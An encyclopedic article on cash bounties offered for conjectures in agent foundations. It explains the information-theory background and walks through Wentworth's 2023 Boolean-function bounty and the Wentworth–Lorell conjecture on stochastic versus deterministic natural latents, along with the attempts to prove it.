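# Small bounties for conjectures in agent foundations

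## What these bounties are and the mathematics they assume

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason, learn, form concepts and pursue goals. It grew out of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and most people in the field want a theory of very capable AI systems that they can use to make those systems safe. Since about 2018, several of these researchers and others who work on the theory of alignment have offered bounties for single pieces of mathematics. A bounty is a sum promised in public to whoever delivers a stated result, in this case a proof, an algorithm or a counterexample. The sums are usually between a hundred and a few thousand dollars.

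The field's name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute retitled its overview paper in 2016 to begin with "Agent Foundations", to distinguish the work from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. The supporting papers covered questions such as how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how a self-improving agent can rely on its successor's reasoning. Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia* and to the definition of computation. With a mathematical account of what an agent is, one could work out how agents may act and how to build them safely.

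In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 15), John Wentworth, an independent researcher who tries to formalize abstraction, described the ideal agent as a limiting case that no real agent reaches. A human comes closer to it than the bacterium *E. coli* does, and both come much closer than a rock. Real agents can therefore be used to check the mathematics. One family of theorems appears to show that if nobody can drain a system of money by trading with it, the system must be maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Financial markets are very hard to drain, yet a market as a whole need not have a utility function, because the rate at which its traders will swap Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders got rich earlier. Wentworth concluded that the theorems rest on a tacit assumption that there is no such path dependence, and that they needed repair.

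In the same interview Wentworth gave the rule of thumb that theorems about a bad definition assume a lot and prove little. A conjecture about a new definition is therefore partly a test of the definition. If the conjecture holds with good constants, the definition is probably sensible, and if it fails badly, the researchers learn early that the definition probably isn't. Such tests matter more in agent foundations than in most fields because there are hardly any experiments. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes working days spent reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, with no point at which an experiment would have helped. A commenter on the essay objects that a theory of agency can be tested on humans and existing AI models, and that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything. The objection seems right about the limits of what a bounty can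 buy, because a proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe any agent that exists.

### Who offers the money, and why to strangers

Wentworth and a regular collaborator, David Lorell, have posted several $500 bounties. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded that works on the theory of alignment, has offered $5,000 at a time for algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment out of learning theory. She ran a $50,000 prize for work on it through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER).

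Few people work in agent foundations, which is one reason to pay outsiders. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for the field's 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University and planned for about 35 people. The field's questions often belong to older subjects with more researchers, such as information theory or algorithm design. If a researcher can state a question without its motivation, a specialist can answer it without holding any view about AI. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, from May 2023, presents its two questions as self-contained, and ARC also posted them on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians.

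The posters had other motives too. ARC was willing to pay for help in "realizing we should give up on it". Kosoy said the main reason for the prize was recruitment, since ALTER would consider the winners for research jobs and a contest without mentoring identifies people who can work with little guidance.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős offered rewards for solving hundreds of his own problems, ranging from $25 to thousands of dollars depending on how hard he thought each one was. Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) traces the custom to the cafés of early twentieth-century Poland, where mathematicians offered a bottle of wine or a good meal for a solution.

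### The parts of an offer

Every bounty needs a statement exact enough for a stranger to tell when the work is finished. For instance, ARC asked whether an algorithm can do a certain job on partly filled matrices within a given running time. Wentworth and Lorell asked for a proof that whenever one kind of variable exists to within an error ε, a tidier kind exists to within roughly the same error.

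Wentworth and Lorell would accept an error of 2ε or 3ε as "roughly" in that conjecture, and reserved judgement on anything much larger. They also wanted the bound to hold for every ε, so an approximation valid only for very small errors would earn nothing. ARC would accept either an algorithm or a proof that no algorithm is fast enough (a lower bound), and the proof could rest on any hardness assumption already in the literature. The write-up had to be about as easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Kosoy's prize had much looser criteria. It required a substantial contribution on one of several listed topics, with either a new theorem that is difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with an array of natural properties.

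Some bounties close within weeks, and others have no deadline. Wentworth gave solvers of a 2023 problem about six weeks, ARC left each question open for three months or until somebody solved it, and Kosoy allowed a little over a year. Wentworth and Lorell set no closing date for their 2025 conjectures.

The judge is usually the person who wants the answer and so knows best whether a result is useful, but the solver has to trust that person's good faith. Kosoy spread the decision over a panel of four, each scoring from 0 to 4, and the main prize required 12 points out of 16. Solvers also have to trust the Combinatorics Foundation, which promises on its *Erdős Problems* page to honour Erdős's old rewards "within reason" once a peer-reviewed journal has published the solution, but keeps the right to pay all, part or none of an award.

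Partial payments reward solvers who get most of the way to a solution. Ronald Graham, who looked after Erdős's reward fund, told Quanta Magazine that if he paid for a new result that came very close to a $500 conjecture, "it's hard to know where to draw the line". One remedy is to set prizes for individual steps in advance. Erdős Problems, a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists $250 for the value of a certain limit and $100 for a proof that the limit exists. ARC promised to consider smaller prizes for partial progress. In one of their offers, Wentworth and Lorell said they might divide the money among people who had posted major intermediate steps, which gives solvers a reason to share unfinished work they would usually be tempted to keep to themselves.

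A counterexample generally earns less than a proof. Erdős offered $500 for a proof of his "happy ending" conjecture, about convex polygons among scattered points, but only $100 for a disproof, according to Erdős Problems. Wentworth and Lorell said they might pay a fraction of their prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems. This is reasonable, because a counterexample that rules out an error of 3ε may leave 10ε possible, and a theorem with 10ε would still be useful. For its questions, ARC offered the same prize for the fast algorithm as for a proof that it cannot exist, because ARC would have learned as much from either.

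Bounties differ from the larger contests that alignment researchers have also run in what triggers payment. LessWrong, the web forum where most of these offers appeared, defines a bounty as payment for a one-off task, and notes that people often call it a prize when a competition decides the winner. The distinction is not always kept, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used both words for the same offer. In early 2022 ARC invited proposals for getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, received 197, and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. *Announcement* reports that Mowshowitz and Slepnev split $20,000 among four of ten entries in the 2018 round of the AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded. Both contests paid for the best entries they received. With a bounty, the poster has already stated the theorem, and essays about it earn nothing, however thoughtful.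 Kosoy's prize falls between the two types, since it ranked entries against one another but also set a minimum standard that all of them might miss.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Wentworth and Lorell's conjectures are about probability, with errors measured in units of information. A small example introduces the quantities involved. Let X and Y be two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. The pairs 00 and 11 then have probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have probability 0.05 each.

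The entropy of X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a fair bit this comes to exactly 1 bit. Entropy also has a concrete reading, as a floor on the average number of yes-or-no questions that somebody needs to find out the value. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Here, whichever value Y takes, X matches it with probability 0.9, so

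H(X|Y) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

That may be more than one would expect, given that anyone who sees Y can guess X correctly nine times in ten. Most of it comes from the rare disagreements. Even at 99% agreement, about 0.08 bits would remain, so requiring H(X|Y) to be nearly zero is strict. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses this requirement to define when one variable approximately determines another.

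Mutual information is the uncertainty that Y removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X when Z is already known.

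KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

Suppose P is the true distribution of the two bits and Q is a model that treats them as independent, with probability 0.25 for every pair. The two agreeing pairs contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.763, the two disagreeing pairs contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −0.232, and the sum is 0.531 bits. This is the mutual information again, because I(X;Y) is the KL divergence of the true joint distribution from the one in which X and Y are independent. A claim such as "these two variables are independent" can therefore hold approximately, to within ε bits, and the natural-latent bounties state their conditions in that form.

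KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of P and Q matters. Swapping them in the example gives about 0.737 bits instead of 0.531. D(P‖Q) is also infinite if Q assigns probability zero to any event that P allows, however rare the event.

### Latent variables

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what is observed. The standard example is the bias of a coin. Two batches of flips from the same coin are correlated, since many heads in the first suggest many in the second. The bias accounts for all of this correlation, so someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first.

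The two bits above can also have a latent Λ, a hidden fair bit of which X and Y are noisy copies. Each copy is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time. X and Y agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90, matching the 90% agreement above. Given Λ, X and Y are independent, so I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

But a second model fits equally well. Its latent is a fair bit that X copies perfectly and Y copies with a 10% error rate. The four pairs have the same probabilities as before, so no amount of data about X and Y could distinguish the two models. The latents still differ, because the second model's latent equals X, and knowing X leaves about 0.298 bits of uncertainty about the first model's hidden bit.

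In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents in this situation, which have learned to make identical predictions about the same environment but explain it with different latent variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that it can express its latents in terms of the other's. They call a latent natural if it meets two requirements, exactly or to within a small ε. The latent must account for the correlation between the observables, and either observable alone must give as much information about the latent as the pair does. Both latents in the example meet the first requirement but fail the second. For the hidden bit Λ, someone who has seen X still gains about 0.171 bits of information about Λ from seeing Y.

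## Wentworth's 2023 bounty on functions that survive missing inputs

In the May 2023 post *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, Wentworth offered $500 for the answer to a question about missing inputs to functions that take a string of bits and return a single bit. Only some of these functions remain predictable when a few input bits are unknown.

XOR is the worst case. It returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so a single unknown bit leaves the output at 50/50 even if all the others are known. Majority, which returns whichever value most of its inputs have, tolerates missing inputs much better. If 10% of a long random string is missing, a guess at the output based on the visible bits is right about 90% of the time.

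Wentworth had already argued that nearly all functions behave like XOR. Suppose we choose each of a function's outputs by flipping a coin. With k input bits unknown, there are 2^k ways to complete the input, and close to half of them give a 1. The known inputs then provide roughly 0.7 × 2^−k bits of information about the output, which is less than a thousandth of a bit when ten inputs are unknown.

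Wentworth was interested in the exceptions because of his work on natural abstractions, the concepts that very different agents would all be expected to form. For agents with different data to agree on whether something is an apple, the function that sorts images into apples and non-apples has to return the same result even though each agent misses different parts of the scene. The post treats learning a word in the same way. Alice has a function in mind, points at things around her and says "apple" or something else. Bob, a baby, has to work out which function she means without seeing everything she sees.

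### The channel between Alice and Bob

The formal problem has three steps:

- Alice picks a function f from n bits to one bit.
- Nature draws m inputs, each uniformly at random from the 2^n possible strings. For each input it also draws a random set S of s positions.
- For each input, Bob sees the set S, the bits at those s positions, and the value of f on the full string.

Alice picks her function f at random, and the task is to find the probabilities P(f) that maximize the mutual information I(f;Y), where Y is everything Bob sees. That maximum is the channel's capacity, the most that Bob can learn on average about which function Alice picked.

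Wentworth expected that Alice would mostly have to pick insensitive functions, because Bob can hardly tell sensitive ones apart. A solution would then have identified the insensitive functions without anyone having to define "insensitive" first.

Wentworth wanted a human-understandable description of the best distribution, showing which functions are most probable, how fast the probability falls away from them, how much probability a typical random function gets, and which functions get none. Wentworth would not pay for a proof that a best distribution exists, or for a program that finds it given enough computing power. There are 2^(2^n) functions on n bits, more than four billion at n = 5, so listing them all is impractical. Wentworth was willing to pay part or all of the bounty for variations, including results that hold only in some limit, and set the deadline at the end of June.

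### Benton's answer for very large m

In a comment collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton solved the case where the number of samples m goes to infinity while n and s stay fixed.

Fixing the values at s of the n positions leaves 2^(n−s) possible inputs, which form a slice. When Bob sees those values, he knows which slice the input came from but not which input in the slice it was, so he can only record how often f equals 1 there. With enough samples, every slice turns up many times, and by the law of large numbers the frequencies give Bob the exact number of ones on each slice. He can learn nothing more about f from the samples.

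Two functions with the same count on every slice therefore look identical to Bob, and Benton put such functions together in a class. In the limit, Bob learns the class of Alice's function with certainty and nothing else. The mutual information is then just the entropy of the class, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. Capacity is the logarithm of the number of classes. How Alice divides a class's probability among its members makes no difference, and if she divides it evenly the formula is

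P(f) = 1 / (number of classes × number of functions in f's class)

The smallest interesting case has n = 2 and s = 1, so Bob sees one of the two input bits each time. There are four slices with two inputs each. The counts of ones for five of the sixteen functions are:

| Function | First bit 0 | First bit 1 | Second bit 0 | Second bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
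| Copy the first bit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XNOR (the negation of XOR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

XOR and XNOR are the only two of the sixteen functions with the same four counts, so there are 15 classes and the capacity is log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits, compared with 4 bits if Bob could identify every function. XOR and XNOR get probability 1/30 each, and the other fourteen functions get 1/15 each.

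Another commenter in the thread pointed out that Alice can drop one of the two functions. If two functions produce the same observations with the same probabilities, moving all the probability from one to the other loses no information. This argument works for any m, and it partly answers Wentworth's question about which functions get zero probability. For instance, every XOR of more than s bits equals 1 on exactly half of every slice, so Alice never needs more than one of them.

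### Which functions end up alone in their class

Benton thought the size of a class would roughly track sensitivity, since a sensitive function has close to half ones on most slices, as do a great many other functions. Mathematicians have studied these classes in terms of Fourier coefficients. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (Chen, 2026) uses the fact that the counts of ones on all slices of s positions determine the function's Fourier coefficients up to degree s, and vice versa. Those coefficients measure how strongly the output correlates with the XOR of each set of at most s inputs.

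Majority is a weighted voting function, meaning that it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (2012) recounts Chow's 1961 theorem that the coefficients of degree 0 and 1 distinguish any such function from all other Boolean functions. Majority, like every other voting function, is therefore alone in its class once Bob sees at least one bit per input, and gets the highest probability Benton's formula allows. In the two-bit example, the fourteen functions with a class to themselves are exactly the voting functions.

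Chen proved that almost every function shares its class with others if Bob sees clearly fewer than half of the input bits, and is alone in its class if he sees clearly more. The change is sharp, and with a thousand input bits it happens within about 70 of s = 500.

This is a problem for Benton's answer as a description of insensitive functions. Suppose Bob sees 900 of 1,000 bits, which matches Wentworth's example of majority with 10% of the bits missing. Nearly every function is then alone in its class and gets the same probability as majority, so Alice almost always picks a function that looks like random noise, the opposite of what Wentworth had expected.

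The discrepancy comes from letting m go to infinity. With a random function, Bob gets very little information from each sample, but with unlimited samples he can eventually learn everything. Even with only ten bits hidden, he needs hundreds of thousands of samples from a single slice to tell whether it has 512 ones or 513. Children learn the word "apple" from far fewer examples, and Wentworth's intuition about Alice's choice seems to be about small m.

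### Fewer samples

The problem is easy with a single sample. Bob can learn at most one bit from one output value. If he misses at least one input bit, Alice can reach that maximum only by choosing with equal probability between the two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", which are insensitive to their inputs. Any other function depends on some input that Bob might not see.

Benton expected overlapping slices to cause trouble when there are finitely many samples but more than one, because there is no clean way to combine an observation of some positions with an observation of others. He suggested changing the problem so that the slices do not overlap, for example by using the same random set S for every sample. Wentworth liked the suggestion and said that good solutions to such variants would probably qualify for money too, but nobody in the thread produced one.

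A later commenter noted that the problem is hard even at s = 0, where Bob sees the outputs and none of the inputs. Then only the fraction p of inputs on which Alice's function returns 1 matters, and Bob sees how many ones come up in m draws. Information theorists call this the binomial channel. Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Binomial Channel* that when p can take any value from 0 to 1, as it nearly can for large n, exactly one distribution of p is best. It is symmetric around 1/2 and gives positive probability to only finitely many values of p, always including 0 and 1, which correspond to the constant functions. The number of these values grows at least as fast as √(m log log m) and no faster than about m/2.

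Capacity in this case is close to ½ log₂(πm/2e) bits for large m. A hundred samples give about 2.9 bits, and Alice has to quadruple the number of samples to send one more bit. Benton's limit for functions of 20 bits is about 20 bits, and reaching it would take trillions of samples. Favano and colleagues also showed that a smooth distribution concentrated near p = 0 and p = 1 does almost as well as the best one. Alice should favour nearly constant functions because chance affects the count less when p is near 0 or 1, so Bob can tell neighbouring values of p apart more easily.

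Other commenters tried to construct good functions for moderate m from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can reconstruct it from a damaged copy. A code's decoder sorts the 2^n inputs into 2^k groups, and Alice chooses one output value at random for each group. If Bob could work out the group from the s bits he sees, he would learn one new bit about Alice's function from each sample, as long as m is well below 2^(k/2), so that groups rarely repeat.

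The commenter who worked this out also explained why it fails. A decoder works on codewords that have lost a few bits. In Wentworth's problem the inputs are uniformly random, so most are far from any codeword, and different sets of visible bits lead the decoder to different groups. The commenter was unsure whether the fault lay in the solution or in the problem, since the world is not random. Another reader proposed assigning the groups at random and taking a majority vote over repeated trials, but did not prove that the groups would be consistent enough.

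### Objections to uniform inputs

The apple example has the same difficulty. Almost no random strings of pixels are pictures of apples, so if Bob learned from uniformly random images, he would almost never see one. A commenter who raised this added that real teachers choose their examples, while those in the formal problem all come from nature.

I think these objections don't affect the mathematics but seriously weaken its link with language. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a viewer can fill in a missing pixel from the ones around it. Whether a concept survives missing data then depends at least as much on how the inputs are correlated as on the function. When the inputs are independent and uniform, all the robustness has to come from the function itself.

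### What Wentworth paid, and what happened to the question

Wentworth replied to Benton that the answer "clears the bar for at least some prize money", and that the amount would depend on what else arrived by the deadline. Wentworth added that the answer would have been stronger with an understandable example function for each class, so that Alice could reach capacity by choosing among the examples. There appears to be no public record of how much Benton received, or of a payment to anyone else.

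There is also no sign that Wentworth used the result. Wentworth (2025) reports in *The Plan*, an annual account of the research programme, that natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024. Natural latents address the same concern about missing data, but their conditions apply to the joint distribution of the observables, so correlations between inputs matter.

By November 2025 Wentworth had returned to the original question in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*. The post starts from a gas in a box, where collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until an observer can predict little beyond conserved quantities such as energy. It repeats the argument that nearly all functions are sensitive, and concludes that characterizing the insensitive ones would be useful. This is very close to what Wentworth had offered the bounty for two and a half years earlier,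 but the post doesn't mention the bounty or Benton's classes.

The only partial characterization Wentworth recalls there is that voting functions are the least sensitive in some technical sense. This needs qualifying, because *Public projects, Boolean functions and the borders of Border's theorem* (2015) points out that majority has the highest average sensitivity of all monotone functions, meaning those whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0 to 1. Average sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped. On 101 bits, it is 101 for XOR, about 50 for a random function, about 8 for majority, and 1 for a function that copies a single input.

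Copying one input even beats majority when 10% of the bits go missing at random, since an agent can then guess the output correctly 95% of the time. But an agent missing the copied bit knows nothing about the output, whereas with majority every agent can guess about equally well. For concepts that different agents are supposed to share, majority looks like the better model, and average sensitivity is the wrong thing to minimize.

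One reader of the 2025 post also complained that Wentworth never defines "insensitive" and proposed defining it through symmetries. Another replied with the example of a string of coin flips in which the laws of physics turn over an even number of coins at every step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even is then conserved, just as energy is, but someone who sees all the coins except one cannot tell which it is.

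## The $500 conjecture on natural latents

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that two definitions of a natural latent are nearly interchangeable. The stricter definition rules out latents that contain irrelevant noise, which the looser one allows. It gives shorter proofs and stronger theorems, but it seemed to cover fewer cases. They conjectured that whenever some latent meets the looser definition to within a small error, some latent also meets the stricter one to within about the same error. Nobody proved this until August 2026.

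### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Both definitions concern two observables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Λ is a stochastic natural latent to within ε if it meets three conditions:

- Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε
- First redundancy condition: I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε
- Second redundancy condition: I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation and redundancy are the two requirements for a natural latent from the opening section, written as limits on the error. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are two well-separated chunks of the gas and the latent is its temperature. Redundancy holds because either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Mediation holds because, given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in the other.

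A deterministic natural latent has to meet the same mediation condition, but the redundancy conditions become

- H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε
- H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε

Either observable alone must now nearly settle the value of Λ. These conditions imply the stochastic ones, because

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = H(Λ|X₁) − H(Λ|X₁,X₂) ≤ H(Λ|X₁)

and the same holds with the observables swapped. The term that drops out, H(Λ|X₁,X₂), is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen everything. The stochastic definition ignores this uncertainty and the deterministic one counts it as error. For the hidden bit in the opening section, the redundancy error is 0.171 bits under the stochastic definition and 0.298 bits under the deterministic one.

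### The case with no error

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose the block {1,2} or {3,4}, then draw X₁ and X₂ independently at random from that block. The pair (1,2) can occur, but (2,3) cannot.

The block label is a deterministic natural latent with zero error. Given the label, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and each determines the label, since the values 1 and 2 occur only in the first block and 3 and 4 only in the second.

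Now let Λ be the block label together with an unrelated coin flip. X₁ and X₂ are still independent given Λ. Neither observable contains information about the flip, so X₂ still adds nothing about Λ once X₁ is known, and all three stochastic errors stay at zero. But H(Λ|X₁) is now 1 bit, because the data don't determine the flip, and it would be a thousand bits with a thousand flips.

To remove such noise, Wentworth and Lorell replace the value of Λ with the probabilities that an observer would assign to its possible values. Someone who sees X₁ = 1 or X₁ = 2 assigns probability 1/2 to "first block, heads" and 1/2 to "first block, tails". Someone who sees 3 or 4 assigns the same split to the second block. Because the flip adds the same 50/50 split in every case, there are only two different sets of probabilities, one for each block.

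The same procedure works for any stochastic natural latent with zero error:

1. Let f₁(x₁) be the distribution of Λ given X₁ = x₁, and f₂(x₂) its distribution given X₂ = x₂. Exact redundancy means that each equals the distribution of Λ given both values, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for every pair that can occur. Call this common value D.
2. Either observable determines D, so both deterministic redundancy errors are zero.
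3. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet each of them determines D. Two independent variables can only agree on something that doesn't vary, so Λ fixes D.
4. For someone who knows D, Λ carries no further information about the observables, because the probabilities of Λ depend on the observables only through D. The distribution of X₁ and X₂ given D is therefore the same as their distribution given Λ, under which they are independent. So D also satisfies mediation.

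### Why a small error makes the problem hard

The first step fails if there is any error, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are then only approximately equal. Nearly equal distributions are still different values of D, so X₁ and X₂ would usually give different answers.

Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂. Its redundancy error is about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips adds roughly half a bit of information about the bias, however large the batches are. This is fairly small compared with the 3.9 bits of mutual information between the batches.

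The deterministic error is far worse. If we write the bias to 20 binary digits, it has 20 bits of entropy, and a thousand flips provide only about 4.4 of them. The last digits are effectively noise, like the extra coin flip in the block example, except that there is no clean line between them and the useful digits. We can try to fix this by keeping only the leading digits:

| Binary digits of the bias kept | Mediation error (bits) | Deterministic redundancy error (bits) |
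|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | about 0 | 15.6 |

With four digits, both errors are about half a bit, nearly the same as the stochastic error of the full bias. The conjecture is that a similar compromise exists for every distribution, even when the latent isn't a number and has no leading digits.

In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 proof that Wentworth and Lorell later withdrew, a reader gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goosebumps. If you know whether the mirror is foggy, you may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from whether you have goosebumps, but you still don't know what it is. The reply was that the deterministic latent would probably be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror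 fogs. Another reader noticed that this works only if goosebumps depend on roughly the same range.

### What the $500 was for

The bound had to hold for every ε, with 2ε or 3ε close enough, and it had to shrink to zero as ε did. Wentworth and Lorell might waive the second requirement if a solver could spread the extra error over many systems so that each system's share became negligible. The proof needed to be only about as rigorous as their own posts, and a counterexample might earn part of the money.

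The coin example shows why the multiple of ε matters. With an error of half a bit, a bound of 3ε guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 1.5 bits. A bound of 10ε allows 5 bits, but a constant latent, which carries no information, already achieves 3.9 bits. Each batch would need about 5,000 flips before a 10ε bound improved on the constant latent. A loose bound is still useful when ε is tiny, but many of the examples that Wentworth and Lorell care about have moderate errors.

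### Translating between two agents

A theorem about two agents motivated the conjecture. The agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that any latent Bob uses determines hers, as long as his satisfies mediation.

If Alice's latent A is a deterministic natural latent, she has this guarantee. Let ε_red be the error in her redundancy conditions and ε_med the mediation error of Bob's latent B. Wentworth and Lorell proved that

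H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

They used diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof of the same kind of result. One way to do the algebra is to split Alice's remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H(A|B) = I(A;X₁|B) + H(A|B,X₁)

The second part is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone nearly determines A. For the first part,

I(A;X₁|B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|B) + I(A;X₁|B,X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

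because B mediates between the observables and X₂ also nearly determines A. Informally, X₁ and X₂ both contain A, and anything they share has to pass through Bob's latent.

For the coin, let A be whichever of heads or tails came up more often in the first batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about A. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about A.

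No other kind of latent gives Alice the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. X₁ alone and X₂ alone must therefore each determine Alice's latent, which is the deterministic redundancy condition.

In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had a weaker version of this theorem for stochastic natural latents, which needed the extra assumption that the agents' latents are independent given the observables. A small example shows what can go wrong without it. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let Alice's latent be an unrelated coin flip C, and let Bob's be the XOR of C and X₁. Each latent on its own carries no information about the observables, and each is a stochastic natural latent with zero error. But the two latents together determine X₁, so Alice's latent adds information about the observables once Bob's is known.

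Alice can satisfy the assumption by replacing the value of her latent with a new one drawn from its distribution given X₁ and X₂, using fresh randomness. The theorem then applies to the replacement but not to the original latent. Wentworth and Lorell later called this an "ugly and confusing caveat" that affected the whole paper. They had known that deterministic latents would give a cleaner theorem, but worried that the conditions would be too narrow to apply to much of the real world.

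If true, the conjecture would remove that worry, because Alice could use a deterministic natural latent, with little loss, wherever a stochastic one existed. Her latent would also be approximately unique, since by the theorem any two deterministic natural latents over the same observables approximately determine each other, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* points out. Stochastic ones lack this guarantee because each can contain any amount of different noise. Wentworth and Lorell rewrote the paper for deterministic latents in September 2025. The rewritten theorem holds whether or not the conjecture is true, but it applies in more cases if the conjecture is true.

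### Attempts at a proof

Some deterministic latents are available for any distribution. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out that a constant latent has only a mediation error, I(X₁;X₂). Latents that copy X₁ or X₂ have only a redundancy error, H(X₁|X₂) or H(X₂|X₁) respectively. At least one of these three latents has a small error if the observables are nearly independent or nearly identical.

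A commenter showed that this isn't enough. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a deterministic natural latent with zero error, but the constant latent and the copies of X₁ and X₂ each have an error of k bits. A proof therefore needs a way to pick out the shared part.

Most people who replied to the offer tried to build the deterministic latent by coarsening the stochastic one. One reader imagined picking one of 32 coins at random and flipping it in two batches of 200. Each coin had a five-digit binary label giving its bias, and the reader suggested keeping only the first digit. One of the posters answered that the batches would not be close to independent given one digit, as in the table above, but agreed that this was a good approach. A proof would have to show that there is always a cutoff at which both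 kinds of error are small.

Without a numerical label, one can group values of Λ that lead to similar predictions. Each value λ gives a distribution over the observables, and two commenters proposed dividing the space of distributions into small regions and using the region as the new latent. The redundancy conditions still hold, because discarding information about Λ can't increase the information X₂ adds about the latent once X₁ is known. To control the mediation error, the poster suggested rounding the probabilities that λ gives to the observables. The rounded probabilities stay close to the originals, and the best predictions from the region are, on average, at least as good as the rounded ones, so fine rounding adds little to the mediation error.

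This left the deterministic redundancy conditions to prove, which meant showing that X₁ nearly always determines which region Λ is in. Finer rounding makes this harder because it creates more regions. One commenter had an argument that worked when the error was zero and expected it to extend to small errors, but didn't prove that it did.

Another solver instead grouped values of the data that led to similar beliefs about Λ. The poster at first thought a latent computed from the data could not work, since it gives many observations zero probability, which can make KL divergence infinite. The solver replied that those zeros contribute nothing here, and the poster agreed.

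The solver's test case was two flips of a coin whose bias is either k or 1 − k, with equal probability. When k is close to 0 or 1, the best simple choice is to keep Λ, the variable for which bias the coin has. When k is close to 1/2, a constant latent is better. The better choice changes at about k = 0.08 and k = 0.92. At k = 0.08, both choices have a largest error of 0.40 bits, compared with a stochastic error of 0.20 for Λ, so the ratio is a tolerable 2. But the solver could not find a general rule for constructing the latent that switched between the two choices at the right point, and gave up on a constructive proof.

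### A possible counterexample

One commenter looked for a distribution where the conjecture fails, and built one from three bits:

- X is 1 with probability 0.9.
- Z copies X with probability 0.44, and otherwise is a fresh draw with the same odds.
- Y is a fair coin flip.

The observables are A = X XOR Y and B = Y XOR Z, and the stochastic latent is Y. A and B are then two fair bits that agree about 90% of the time, almost exactly like the pair in the opening section. Y has a mediation error of 0.089 bits and redundancy errors of 0.091, so its largest stochastic error is 0.091. Several candidates for a deterministic latent do much worse:

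| Candidate | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy error (larger of the two) | Largest error ÷ 0.091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y itself | 0.089 | 0.469 | 5.1 |
| Copy of A | 0 | 0.472 | 5.2 |
| Constant | 0.529 | 0 | 5.8 |
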